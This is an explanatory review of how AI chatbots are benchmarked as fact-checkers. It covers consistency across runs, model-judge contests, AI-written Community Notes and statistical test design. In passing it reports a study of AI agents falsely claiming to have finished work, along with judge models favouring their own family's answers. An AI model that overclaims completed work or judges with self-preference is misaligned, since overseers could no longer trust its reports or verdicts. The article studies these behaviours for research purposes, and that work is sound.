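A chatbot can change its answer even when the question is worded identically. For its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It published the first results in October 2026 and plans to publish more reports over the next year.

For the first report, Full Fact's team graded the chatbots' answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), a trade news report, puts the number of models at five. The team used five criteria:

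| Criterion | What a good answer does |
| --- | --- |
| Factuality | Makes accurate claims and represents the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Uses current information and recognises when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Stays materially the same over time and under different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Is balanced on democratic questions and doesn't amplify misinformation |

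The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several also gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between its four nations. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. Inconsistency therefore seems to have been rarer than the report's title, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests.

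Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* makes clear that the consistency criterion covers both whether answers change over time and whether they change with the wording of the question. Consistency can conflict with timeliness, because a chatbot that repeats an outdated figure for ten weeks is more consistent than one that corrects it halfway through.

### Four reasons for a changed answer

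Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong weekly rate of asylum support on Sunday and the right one on Monday. The change has at least four possible explanations.

The first is random variation, since chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. If the model gets the rate wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. Over 70 days, its answers would switch between right and wrong about 22 times:

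69 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 22

A single reversal is therefore weak evidence that anything changed between the two days.

The chatbot may also have found different search results, such as an old government page on Sunday and an updated one on Monday. Or the company may have replaced the model overnight without announcing it. Finally, the government may have changed the rate. If a rise took effect on Monday and the chatbot gave the new rate on both days, it would be wrong on Sunday and right on Monday.

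Ten weeks of daily answers give some clues. Answers that switch back and forth suggest random variation or unstable search results, while one lasting change suggests an update or a change in the world. If answers to many unrelated questions change on the same day, an update is the likeliest cause. But one answer a day can't fully separate the causes. Each needs its own test:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
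| --- | --- | --- |
| Random variation | Ask several times within minutes, with the same model version and the same saved web pages | The answers still differ |
| Search results | On Monday, give the same model version Sunday's saved pages and then Monday's | Each day's pages produce that day's answer |
| Silent update | Keep the saved pages the same and compare a fixed model version with the one the public uses | Only the public version's answers change |
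| Change in the world | Record the correct answer for each day, and include questions whose answers can't change | Answers change only where the correct answer did |

The last three tests also need several runs on each side, because random variation is present in all of them.

Silent updates are especially hard to rule out. Developers can often request a dated version of a model or the latest one, but people who use a public app usually can't choose. Researchers can also easily lose track of the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade answers, requested the latest version of a model called Jev in its main runs and didn't record which version answered. A separate test on the same day did record it, and all 2,250 requests went to the same version. An evaluator of public chatbots could also put the same questions to an open model on their own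 computer, since no company can update that copy.

### How often models contradict themselves

In the Lenz studies, each model judged each claim only once, but researchers who use models as judges have measured how often a model changes its verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with identical prompts and settings. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with a news article, which resembles checking a claim against supplied evidence. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. Even the highest is slightly below the conventional threshold of 0.80, although each model was compared only with itself.

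The models were less consistent when they had to choose the better of two chatbot conversations or call a tie. Qwen3-32B gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. In the rest, at most one of the three possible pairs of runs could match, so two runs agreed on average in no more than this share of cases:

61.3% + 38.7% × 1/3 = 74%

Two identical runs therefore differed at least a quarter of the time. But choosing the better conversation is partly subjective, so this figure may overstate how often the same model would change its answers on factual claims.

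*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) provides figures for fact-checking itself. The study tested models on 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. The models could call a claim correct or incorrect, or say there wasn't enough information. They judged each claim three times, either from memory, with the whole study, or with selected passages from it. The table shows the share of claims on which a model gave the same verdict all three times.

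| Evidence and prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From memory | 79% | 86% | 100% |
| Whole study, short prompt | 71% | 88% | 81% |
| Whole study, detailed prompt | 73% | 100% | 86% |
| Selected passages, short prompt | 77% | 95% | 80% |
| Selected passages, detailed prompt | 95% | 98% | 87% |

GPT-5 changed its verdict at least once on 5% to 29% of the claims, depending on the evidence and the prompt. Because a model's rate of self-contradiction varies with such conditions, an evaluator has to measure it under the same conditions as the main test.

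Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. Given the whole study and the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 never changed its verdict, but it rejected only 45% of the false claims and called 39% correct. GPT-5 contradicted itself on about a quarter of the claims in the same setting, yet 75% of its verdicts were right. Since every claim was false, a model that leans towards answering "incorrect" has an advantage here, as in NewsGuard's audits.

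Some newer results show more stable verdicts. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. The model judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of them. In 43 of the 69 cases where its verdict varied, the verdicts differed on whether the agent had falsely claimed to have finished or had only failed to mention the unfinished work, a distinction as fine as the one between "Mostly True" and "Mixed".

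The number of runs affects these figures, just as the number of models affects a panel disagreement rate. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) tested up to 40 runs per claim and found that the share of claims with unsteady verdicts levelled off after a certain number of runs. With more runs, a steady verdict was also a more reliable sign that conflicting evidence would not change it.

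### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and then picks one. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a lower-scoring token. At temperature zero it always picks the highest-scoring one, so its answer would be the same each time if the scores were exactly the same.

But the scores can vary slightly because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a language model does billions of these calculations, so small differences can add up.

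Companies process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounded result. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many internal sub-networks, and the choice can depend on the other requests in the batch. Different hardware can produce small differences as well. These differences can change the verdict when two labels, such as "True" and "Mostly True", are nearly tied, but not when one label is far ahead. When a model reasons before its verdict, one different word early on can also change the rest of its reasoning.

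Jev gives a probability that an answer meets a grading criterion. When it graded the same material five times, its probabilities usually varied, but only about 3% of the verdicts on one set of answers ever changed. Every change occurred where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how much models' verdicts vary at temperature zero. Four models on Google's cloud platform compared pairs of chatbot answers, ten times per pair, with the model versions held fixed. On one set of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. The highest rate for any model was 9.7%. Gemini flipped about 40% of the time on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly 12% of all comparisons. Ayyagari suspects the server-side causes described above but didn't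 test them separately.

These flips largely cancelled out in Gemini's overall results. Its ranking had the same models at the top in all ten runs, although some in the middle swapped places. The flips don't average out for someone who asks about a single claim.

Researchers who run an open model on their own hardware can often make its output repeatable, but that may only hide its uncertainty. For example, a model that would otherwise choose "True" 55% of the time and "False" 45% of the time will answer "True" every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared this approach with a majority vote over three ordinary runs. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

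| Model | Average single run | Majority of three runs | Sampling turned off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off hurts performance, but the loss compared with an average single run was less than 1 point for every model and could easily be chance. The majority vote improved performance by 1 to 2.5 points.

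### Before and after a published fact-check

In an earlier exercise, Full Fact studied whether its own articles changed the models' answers. From February 2026, reporters who were about to publish a fact-check wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked it again after publication. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

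That figure matches the number of entries in Full Fact's published list, 33 from before publication and six from after. Many entries cover more than one model, so counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts can't be converted into error rates because Full Fact didn't report how many questions it asked.

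Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open a link may have to guess what the post shows. This could explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro described an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT called it a car boot sale. Such errors are weak evidence of how well a model judges an image it can see, although a chatbot that can't open a link should say so.

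After Full Fact published its articles, the models corrected many of their errors. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window got it right the second time. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact when they corrected false answers about burning ambulances and about the commentator Katie Hopkins. These citations are good evidence that chatbots rely on published fact-checks, which would count as leakage in a test of the models' own judgement.

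The models' answers did not always improve after Full Fact published a fact check. Two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation it had falsely attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

The comparison can't show how many of the corrections the articles caused. Other news outlets may have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and Full Fact didn't specify a version of Grok or ChatGPT, so either may have changed. Random variation would also produce apparent corrections. If a model is right about a claim half the time, half of its wrong answers will be followed by right ones when a reporter asks again, even if nobody has published anything.

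To measure the effect of publication, Full Fact would need similar claims without published fact-checks for comparison. Suppose a model was wrong about 40 claims, and the reporters published fact-checks of a random 20 immediately and held back the other 20 for two days. If the model then corrected 14 of the first group and five of the second, publication would account for about nine of the 14 corrections.

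Holding back a fact-check lets a false claim spread for longer, so Full Fact might reasonably refuse. An alternative that avoids the delay would be to ask each question several times before publication and several times after, both with and without Full Fact's site blocked from the search results. The runs before publication would show how much the answers vary without the article, and the blocked runs would show how many corrections depend on the article itself. This would not fully measure the article's indirect influence, because other sites may repeat Full Fact's verdict.

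## Judging written fact-checks instead of labels

Two models can agree about the facts and still choose different labels, as probably happened with many of the one-word verdicts in the first Lenz study. They can also choose the same label for incompatible reasons. Given the invented claim that Norvale spent more on consultants than on road repairs, one model might answer False because the consultants cost slightly less than the repairs, and another because the city hired no consultants. A comparison of labels counts this as agreement, although at least one explanation must be wrong.

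In their test of 84 false health claims, Ghafoor and colleagues compared models' reasons with those of experts. A model matched the expert if it identified the same type of error in the claim, such as a hasty generalisation, and supported it in similar terms. GPT-5 matched the expert on 32% of the claims, Qwen3-32B on 15% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 8%, although all three gave the right verdict far more often. Reasons that differed from the expert's could still be sound. Only 19% of GPT-5's individual arguments matched an expert's, but 82% either matched or passed further checks that they reflected the study and justified the verdict.

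A correct verdict can also come with a faulty explanation. *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 older models and found this in 3.5% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. Some faults are minor. For example, GPT-4o correctly accepted that bamboo can grow 35 inches in a day, but converted this to 91 centimetres instead of 89. The label can also contradict the model's reading of the evidence, as it did for the claim about Labor Day. Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 such answers when they gave ten models identical evidence.

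### FactArena: models judging models

Lin, Chen and colleagues built FactArena, an automated contest between 16 models, most released in 2025 (*Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, 2026). They randomly drew 400 claims from HOVER and FEVEROUS, two public datasets based on Wikipedia whose claims combine several facts.

Each model works through a claim in three stages. It first splits the claim into smaller statements that someone could check separately. It then receives the title and snippet of the top Google result for the claim and lists the facts that would help verify the claim. Finally, it writes a justification and answers Support or Refute. The second stage tests search only weakly, because the models don't choose their own queries and see only one snippet. Much of the evidence they list must come from memory.

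Four of the contestants also judge: DeepSeek-V3, o4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B. A judge receives two anonymous fact-checks of the same claim in random order, along with a model list of sub-claims and relevant facts from Wikipedia. It picks a winner or declares a tie for the sub-claims, the evidence and four qualities of the justification (helpfulness, informativeness, soundness and readability), and then overall. Judges may not assess their own answers.

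Lin and colleagues turned about 13,000 of these judgments into ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings Ra and Rb, the first should win this share of their contests, with a tie counting as half a win:

1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

The table gives the ratings for half of the models, with the accuracy of their verdicts in the last column.

| Model | Sub-claims | Evidence | Soundness | Overall | Verdict accuracy |
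| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1188 | 1352 | 1293 | 1320 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1096 | 1130 | 1132 | 1128 | 55.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1046 | 1066 | 1082 | 1084 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1051 | 1042 | 1053 | 1047 | 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 973 | 949 | 958 | 949 | 44.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 920 | 917 | 916 | 920 | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 940 | 908 | 919 | 905 | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 899 | 845 | 841 | 842 | 51.8% |

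The overall ranking differs a good deal from the ranking by accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most accurate verdicts of all 16 models but came fourth overall, and its rating implies it would lose to o3 about 80% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 came second overall with middling accuracy, while Llama 4 Maverick was fifth for accuracy and twelfth overall.

By contrast, the 16 models rank in nearly the same order at every stage, and their order for evidence is identical to their overall order. Lin and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-4.5 on sub-claims and loses on evidence, but their own ratings show the reverse, and both gaps are small. The rankings may be similar partly because a judge rates every stage in a single reply, so a good impression of one stage can affect the ratings of the others. A weak list of sub-claims can also lead to weak evidence later. Researchers can therefore learn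 little from the ratings about which stage a model needs to improve, but they can look through the written outputs for the point where a particular fact-check went wrong.

Lin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone doesn't fully measure a model's ability. They may be right, but the gap could also mean that the judges reward something other than correctness. The judges' instructions don't include the reference verdict, and a justification can score well for helpfulness if it fits the model's own verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

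Both Claude models scored below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing. Under the prompt's rules, models must treat a claim as incorrect if any part of it lacks support, and they can't abstain. In one published example, a model answered Refute to the claim that Denton is an industrial town in Greater Manchester because its evidence contained nothing about industry. A cautious model will often reject true claims under this rule, which may explain some of the low scores.

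#### Making the easy claims harder

For 85 of the 400 claims, every model selected for that claim got the verdict right. Lin and colleagues had o4 mini rewrite each of these claims to reverse its meaning, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. If every model was still right, o4 mini used the weaknesses the judges had noted to write a more complicated version. This could repeat for several rounds.

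Some of the fall was inevitable, because no model had made a mistake on the 85 claims, partly by luck, and that luck would not carry over to new claims. A model that leans towards answering Refute would also do well on a false claim and badly on its true counterpart.

The later rewrites sometimes changed the meaning as well. One original claim correctly stated that the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father, Peter, was voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993. The reversed version denied this. The next version restored the original claim and added that people still debate whether those years were the peak of his career. Its reference verdict is still "Refutes", apparently carried over from the reversed version. GPT-4o rejected the claim because it had no evidence for one sub-claim, o3 accepted it, and the judge preferred GPT-4o's response. If such errors are common, results on the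 harder claims partly reflect how models respond to wrong reference verdicts.

#### Do the judges agree with people?

Five people judged 100 of the contests under the same rules. The four models' joint vote matched the people's judgment 75% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Individual models ranged from 67% for DeepSeek-V3 to 85% for o4 mini, so the joint vote did no better than the best single model. The people's agreement with each other was 0.632, but Lin and colleagues don't name the measure they used.

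The judges agreed with their own panel much more often than with people. On average, a judge matched the panel's majority 92.5% of the time, although this figure is somewhat inflated because each judge's own vote counts towards the majority. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues more generally that consensus among model judges is not evidence of agreement with humans.

One possible reason is that judges favour models related to themselves. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. They ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families ranked them, so differences in quality can't explain the gap. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when they received no scoring criteria. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found no sign of this bias in three model families.

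In FactArena, the top six places went to models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, each of which also had a model on the judging panel. Qwen had a judge on the panel too, but one of its models came fourteenth and the other came last. Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour models from their own families when judging without reference material, and did so less with it.

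*Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists a preference for long answers and sensitivity to the order of answers among the known biases of model judges. FactArena deals with order by randomizing it, but its instructions don't tell judges to discount length, and its informativeness criterion may favor longer answers.

### Community Notes: users judging models

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports how people judged a model's fact-checks in ordinary use. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI writers that propose Community Notes. Li and Bakker's system used Grok to search the web and X. It used GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts, and 42,521 X users rated the notes. The users could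 see which notes came from an AI.

#### How the algorithm rewards agreement across viewpoints

X doesn't simply show the notes with the highest average rating. Its algorithm looks for notes that people rate as helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. In simplified form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

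The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice this viewpoint closely matches the political left and right. Suppose the overall average rating is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient. Three-quarters of them lean left (−1) and the rest lean right (+1). The left-leaning raters rate Note A 1.0 and the right-leaning raters rate it 0.2, while both groups rate Note B 0.8.

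Both notes have an average rating of 0.8. But the algorithm can attribute much of Note A's support to a slant of −0.4, which leaves Note A with a score of 0.1. Note B has no slant and a score of 0.3. X shows a note publicly only if its score passes a threshold.

The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, most strongly for notes with few ratings. This put Li and Bakker's system at a disadvantage, because X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, which leaves their notes less time to collect ratings. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

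#### The results, before and after adjustment

Li and Bakker therefore compared individual ratings as well as the platform's own results. They also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rated helpful by left-leaning users | 80% | 68% |
| Rated helpful by neutral users | 90% | 77% |
| Rated helpful by right-leaning users | 73% | 67% |
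| Average score, all raters | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score, only people who rated every note | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Shown on X, all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Shown on X, notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Shown on X, notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

X showed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human ones, but the difference nearly disappears among notes with similar exposure. Individual ratings favour the AI notes. After adjusting for differences between raters and between notes, Li and Bakker estimate an advantage of about 10 points among neutral raters, a similar advantage among left-leaning raters, and only about 1 point among right-leaning raters. Their conclusion that raters across the spectrum preferred the AI notes is therefore weakly supported for right-leaning raters.

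The AI notes' advantage was also modest when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on one post. These raters scored the two equally 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the other cases. The study gives good evidence that the system's notes were about as acceptable as those of human volunteers, and some evidence that they were more acceptable.

The results also cover whether a claim needs a fact-check at all, which label comparisons leave out. When raters found fault with a note, they marked it as unnecessary 37% of the time for AI notes and 26% for human notes. The AI notes were often marked this way because the system had taken a joke literally. The system had already skipped 29% of the posts it received because it classified them as not needing a note. People later wrote notes on 39% of the skipped posts, but X showed a human note on only 8% of the skipped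 posts.

#### Helpful and accurate are different things

The reasons raters gave suggest that they didn't prefer the AI notes for their accuracy. Raters were more likely to mark AI notes than human notes as having good sources (58% against 51%) and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But critical raters marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often (24% for AI notes and 23% for human ones). Li and Bakker had no professional verdicts to test whether those raters were right.

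In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) checked 634 health notes that raters had found helpful. Only 73% passed a series of automated tests of relevance, correctness and helpfulness, and 89 misrepresented their sources. One note answered a claim about vaccines and heart disease by citing a page that never mentioned vaccines. A note that misrepresents its source may still be true, so these results don't give a factual error rate. The tests also relied on model judges, which have the weaknesses described above. An earlier study by Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on Covid vaccines were entirely accurate (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

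Style may influence raters too. *Truth with a Twist* (2026) found that notes which oversimplify consequences tend to get slightly higher helpfulness ratings.

This matters more when developers design a system to please the raters. Li and Bakker instructed their system to find sources from across the political spectrum, and they filtered out notes that an X model predicted would score badly. X goes further with its own AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes shown publicly in June 2026. According to Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, X trained one of its models on what people had found helpful and uses another to reject notes unlikely to succeed. A high rating for such a system partly shows how well it predicts what raters will like, so a separate check of the facts becomes more important.

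### What written judgments cost

Testing a model with FactArena costs about $15 and takes about three hours, so researchers can repeat it whenever a company releases a new model. Human judgments are harder to get. Li and Bakker's test took three months and used more than 108,000 ratings from volunteers, and they stopped writing notes because they had reached their budget for running the models. Other researchers can't rerun the test on the same posts under the same conditions.

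FactArena's judges choose the better of two answers, and X's users rate whether a note helps, so neither design measures how often two fact-checks state the same facts. *GitSearch* (2026), a study of AI-written notes, comes closer. It includes a scoring guide that a model uses to rate, from 1 to 5, whether an AI note and a human note describe the same facts, events and timelines. The model scores helpfulness separately. If two models answered "Mostly True" and "Mixed", comparing their written fact-checks with the first score could show whether they disagreed about the facts or only about the label.

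## What the studies share, where they differ, and how to design an informative one

The eight main evaluations differ on nearly every choice that affects a score:

| Study | Claims | Search access | Labels | Abstention | Repeat runs | Human verdicts | Headline figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jordanov, May | 1,000 from Lenz users | Two of five systems | Four | No | No | None | Panel disagreed on 67% |
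| Jordanov and colleagues, August | 1,000 from Lenz users | All | Five | No | No | None | Panel disagreed on 63% |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 6,137 from PolitiFact | Some models | Six | Yes | No | PolitiFact's | Summaries raised macro F1 by 233% |
| Sahitaj and colleagues | 17,856 from PolitiFact | Search results supplied in half the tests | Five, three or two | No | Three, majority taken | PolitiFact's | 40.5% accuracy with five labels, 73.4% with two |
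| Renault and colleagues, early version | Posts that X users asked about | Whatever the bots used | None, free text | Possible in free text | No | Fact-checkers rated 100 posts | Bots matched fact-checkers 55–58% of the time; fact-checkers matched each other 64% |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 false narratives | All | None, free text | Possible in free text | No | NewsGuard's fact-checks | About three-quarters debunked |
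| Full Fact | 22 questions | Unclear | None, free text | Possible in free text | Daily for ten weeks | Full Fact's own answers | No single score |
| Lin and colleagues | 400 based on Wikipedia | One search result | Two, plus a written fact-check | No | No | Dataset labels; people judged 100 contests | o3 ranked first |

Comparisons within a row, such as GPT-4o with and without search or Llama with five labels and with two, are mostly sound because the claims and the scoring stay the same. Comparisons between rows are mostly unreliable because a panel disagreement rate, a macro F1 and a contest rating measure different things. Even Lenz's 67% and 63%, which measure the same thing, come from different claims, models and scales.

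None of the eight studies varied all four of search, wording, labels and number of runs in one test. Sahitaj and colleagues came closest, with two evidence conditions, three label sets and three runs per claim. But they scored only the majority verdict from the three runs, so their results don't show how often a model gave different verdicts on the same claim.

### A crossed design

Suppose an evaluator wants to know why two models disagree on 40% of claims. One way to find out is a crossed design, in which every model judges the same claims under every combination of the conditions that might matter:

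- **Search:** off or on.
- **Wording:** the user's own words, or a neutral statement that spells out who, when and what counts.
- **Labels:** five or three.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Running each combination three times on five models produces 120 verdicts per claim. The evaluator should run the combinations in random order over the same few days, so that an unannounced model update or breaking news affects all of them about equally.

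The wording condition tests whether models disagree because they interpret the same vague sentence differently. The claim about researchers' estimate of swallowed plastic is one that models can read in two ways. Jordanov and colleagues argue that none of the disagreement among their five models can come from wording, since all five received the same sentence, but that only rules out differences between texts. If disagreement falls when the statement spells out the intended reading, vagueness was part of the cause.

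Everything else in the prompt should stay fixed, including its layout. Faghih and colleagues cite earlier work in which trivial differences in formatting changed accuracy by up to 76 points.

For the label condition, the evaluator could save money by collecting five-label verdicts and merging them into three afterwards. It's still worth offering only three labels in some runs, to check whether the scale itself changes the models' judgements. If the merged verdicts match the ones that models give when they see only three options, it doesn't, and the extra labels just add detail.

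Search is the hardest condition to interpret because each company's search works differently. DeVerna and colleagues point out that the benefit depends on the queries a model writes, the sources it favours and how it uses what it finds. An evaluator could separate finding evidence from judging it by adding a third setting in which every model receives the same saved pages.

To save money, an evaluator could run all eight combinations on a random subset of the claims and a single combination on the rest. DeVerna and colleagues tested their expensive models on a random half of their 12,275 claims, and the standard models scored much the same on that half as on the full set.

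### Excess disagreement

Repeat runs show how much of the disagreement between two models is ordinary variation. Excess disagreement is what remains after subtracting it:

excess = disagreement between A and B − (A's disagreement with itself + B's disagreement with itself) / 2

If model A rates a claim True 80% of the time and Mostly True 20% of the time, two runs of A differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If model B gives each rating at the same rate as A, then A and B also differ 32% of the time, and the excess is zero. If B's rates are reversed, with True 20% of the time and Mostly True 80%, the models differ with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the excess is 68 − 32 = 36 percentage points.

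The excess on a claim equals half the sum of the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each label. Here that is (0.6² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.36. The true excess can't be negative, and it is zero only if both models have the same probability of choosing each label, but an estimate from a few runs can be negative by chance. With three runs per model, the evaluator can average over nine pairs of runs from different models and three pairs from each model.

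The measure works only if the models run at their ordinary settings. Suppose that, with normal sampling, A answers True to a claim 55% of the time and B answers False 55% of the time. The excess on that claim is 1%, which is right because the models barely differ. With sampling turned off, A might always answer True and B always False. Each would then give the same answer every time, and the excess would be 100%.

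#### An invented example

All the numbers below are invented. Two models judge 1,000 claims. At the start, the models can't search, the claims are in the users' own words, and there are five labels to choose from. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Condition | Disagreement between models | Average disagreement with itself | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 40% | 12% | 28% |
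| Search on for both models | 35% | 13% | 22% |
| Clearer wording | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Three labels | 14% | 6% | 8% |

Of the original 40 points, 12 are ordinary variation. Search removes another 6, clearer wording removes 4, and the shorter scale removes 10, which leaves 8. In the second row, the models contradict themselves slightly more often than before, possibly because each run found different pages.

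The size of each step depends on the order of the changes. Suppose the evaluator had switched to three labels first, with no search and the original wording, and the excess had fallen from 28% to 15%. Switching labels would then account for 13 points instead of 10. It is therefore better to run all eight combinations than only the four in the table. The eight give four estimates of the label effect, one for each pairing of search and wording, and the evaluator can publish them all.

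The last 8% deserves the closest reading, because there the models disagree even when the claim is clear, the labels are few, and the models have web access. But some of the disagreement removed in earlier steps matters too. Merging True with Mostly True also hides cases where one model found a real exception that the other missed. And a person who types a claim into one of these chatbots still faces the 40% disagreement rate, whatever its causes.

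The average pair of models in Lenz's August study disagreed on 37% of claims. If a typical model's verdict changed between runs on 5% of claims, disagreement between models would exceed that by about 32 percentage points. If it changed on 20%, the excess would be about 17 points. One run per claim isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

### How many claims a test needs

Because the claims are the same in every condition, the evaluator can compare conditions claim by claim. Suppose that turning on search lowers disagreement from 40% to 35% of 1,000 claims. Behind that net change, the models might have stopped disagreeing on 125 claims and started disagreeing on 75. The standard error of the difference depends on those two groups:

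√((0.125 + 0.075 − 0.05²) / 1,000) = 0.014

The 95% interval is about two standard errors on either side, or 5 ± 2.8 points. If the evaluator had tested the model with search on 1,000 claims and without search on a different 1,000, the margin would have been 4.2 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

The same reasoning gives the number of claims needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

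claims = 7.85 × (share of claims that change − 0.05²) / 0.05²

"Change" here means that the two models agree under one condition and disagree under the other.

| Design | Claims needed |
| --- | --- |
| Same claims, 10% change | 310 |
| Same claims, 20% change | 620 |
| Same claims, 30% change | 930 |
| Two separate sets | 1,470 in each |

A small pilot can roughly estimate the share that changes. Some of those changes are random, so averaging several runs per claim reduces the number of claims needed. For excess disagreement, the evaluator can calculate the difference in each claim's excess between the two conditions, then compute the standard error from those differences.

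#### Related claims

These formulas assume that claims are independent, but real claims rarely are. Jordanov and colleagues note that Lenz users submit claims in clusters around news events, so the study's published intervals are probably too narrow. They removed near-duplicates with software that compares the meaning of texts, but two different claims about one Senate vote would pass that filter, and an error about the vote may lead a model to get both wrong.

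A standard correction multiplies the number of claims needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of claims per event and r is the correlation between claims about the same event. If, for illustration, m is 5 and r is 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The number of claims needed would rise from 620 to about 1,120, and the margin of error on Lenz's 63% would grow from 3 points to 4.

An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can use a cluster bootstrap. A program draws events at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. Each draw includes all of that event's claims and runs. The program then recalculates the result. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

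The same caution applies to repeat runs. Three runs on 1,000 claims give 3,000 verdicts per model but still only 1,000 claims. Once there are enough runs to measure how often a model disagrees with itself, extra money is usually better spent on new claims.

#### Small groups and shifting groups

A set of claims can be large enough overall but far too small for comparing topics within it. Lenz's 997 August claims included 53 about finance. The panel disagreed on 62% of those, with an interval from 49% to 74%. That interval includes the 54% disagreement rate for history claims, so the data don't show whether finance claims divide models more than history claims do.

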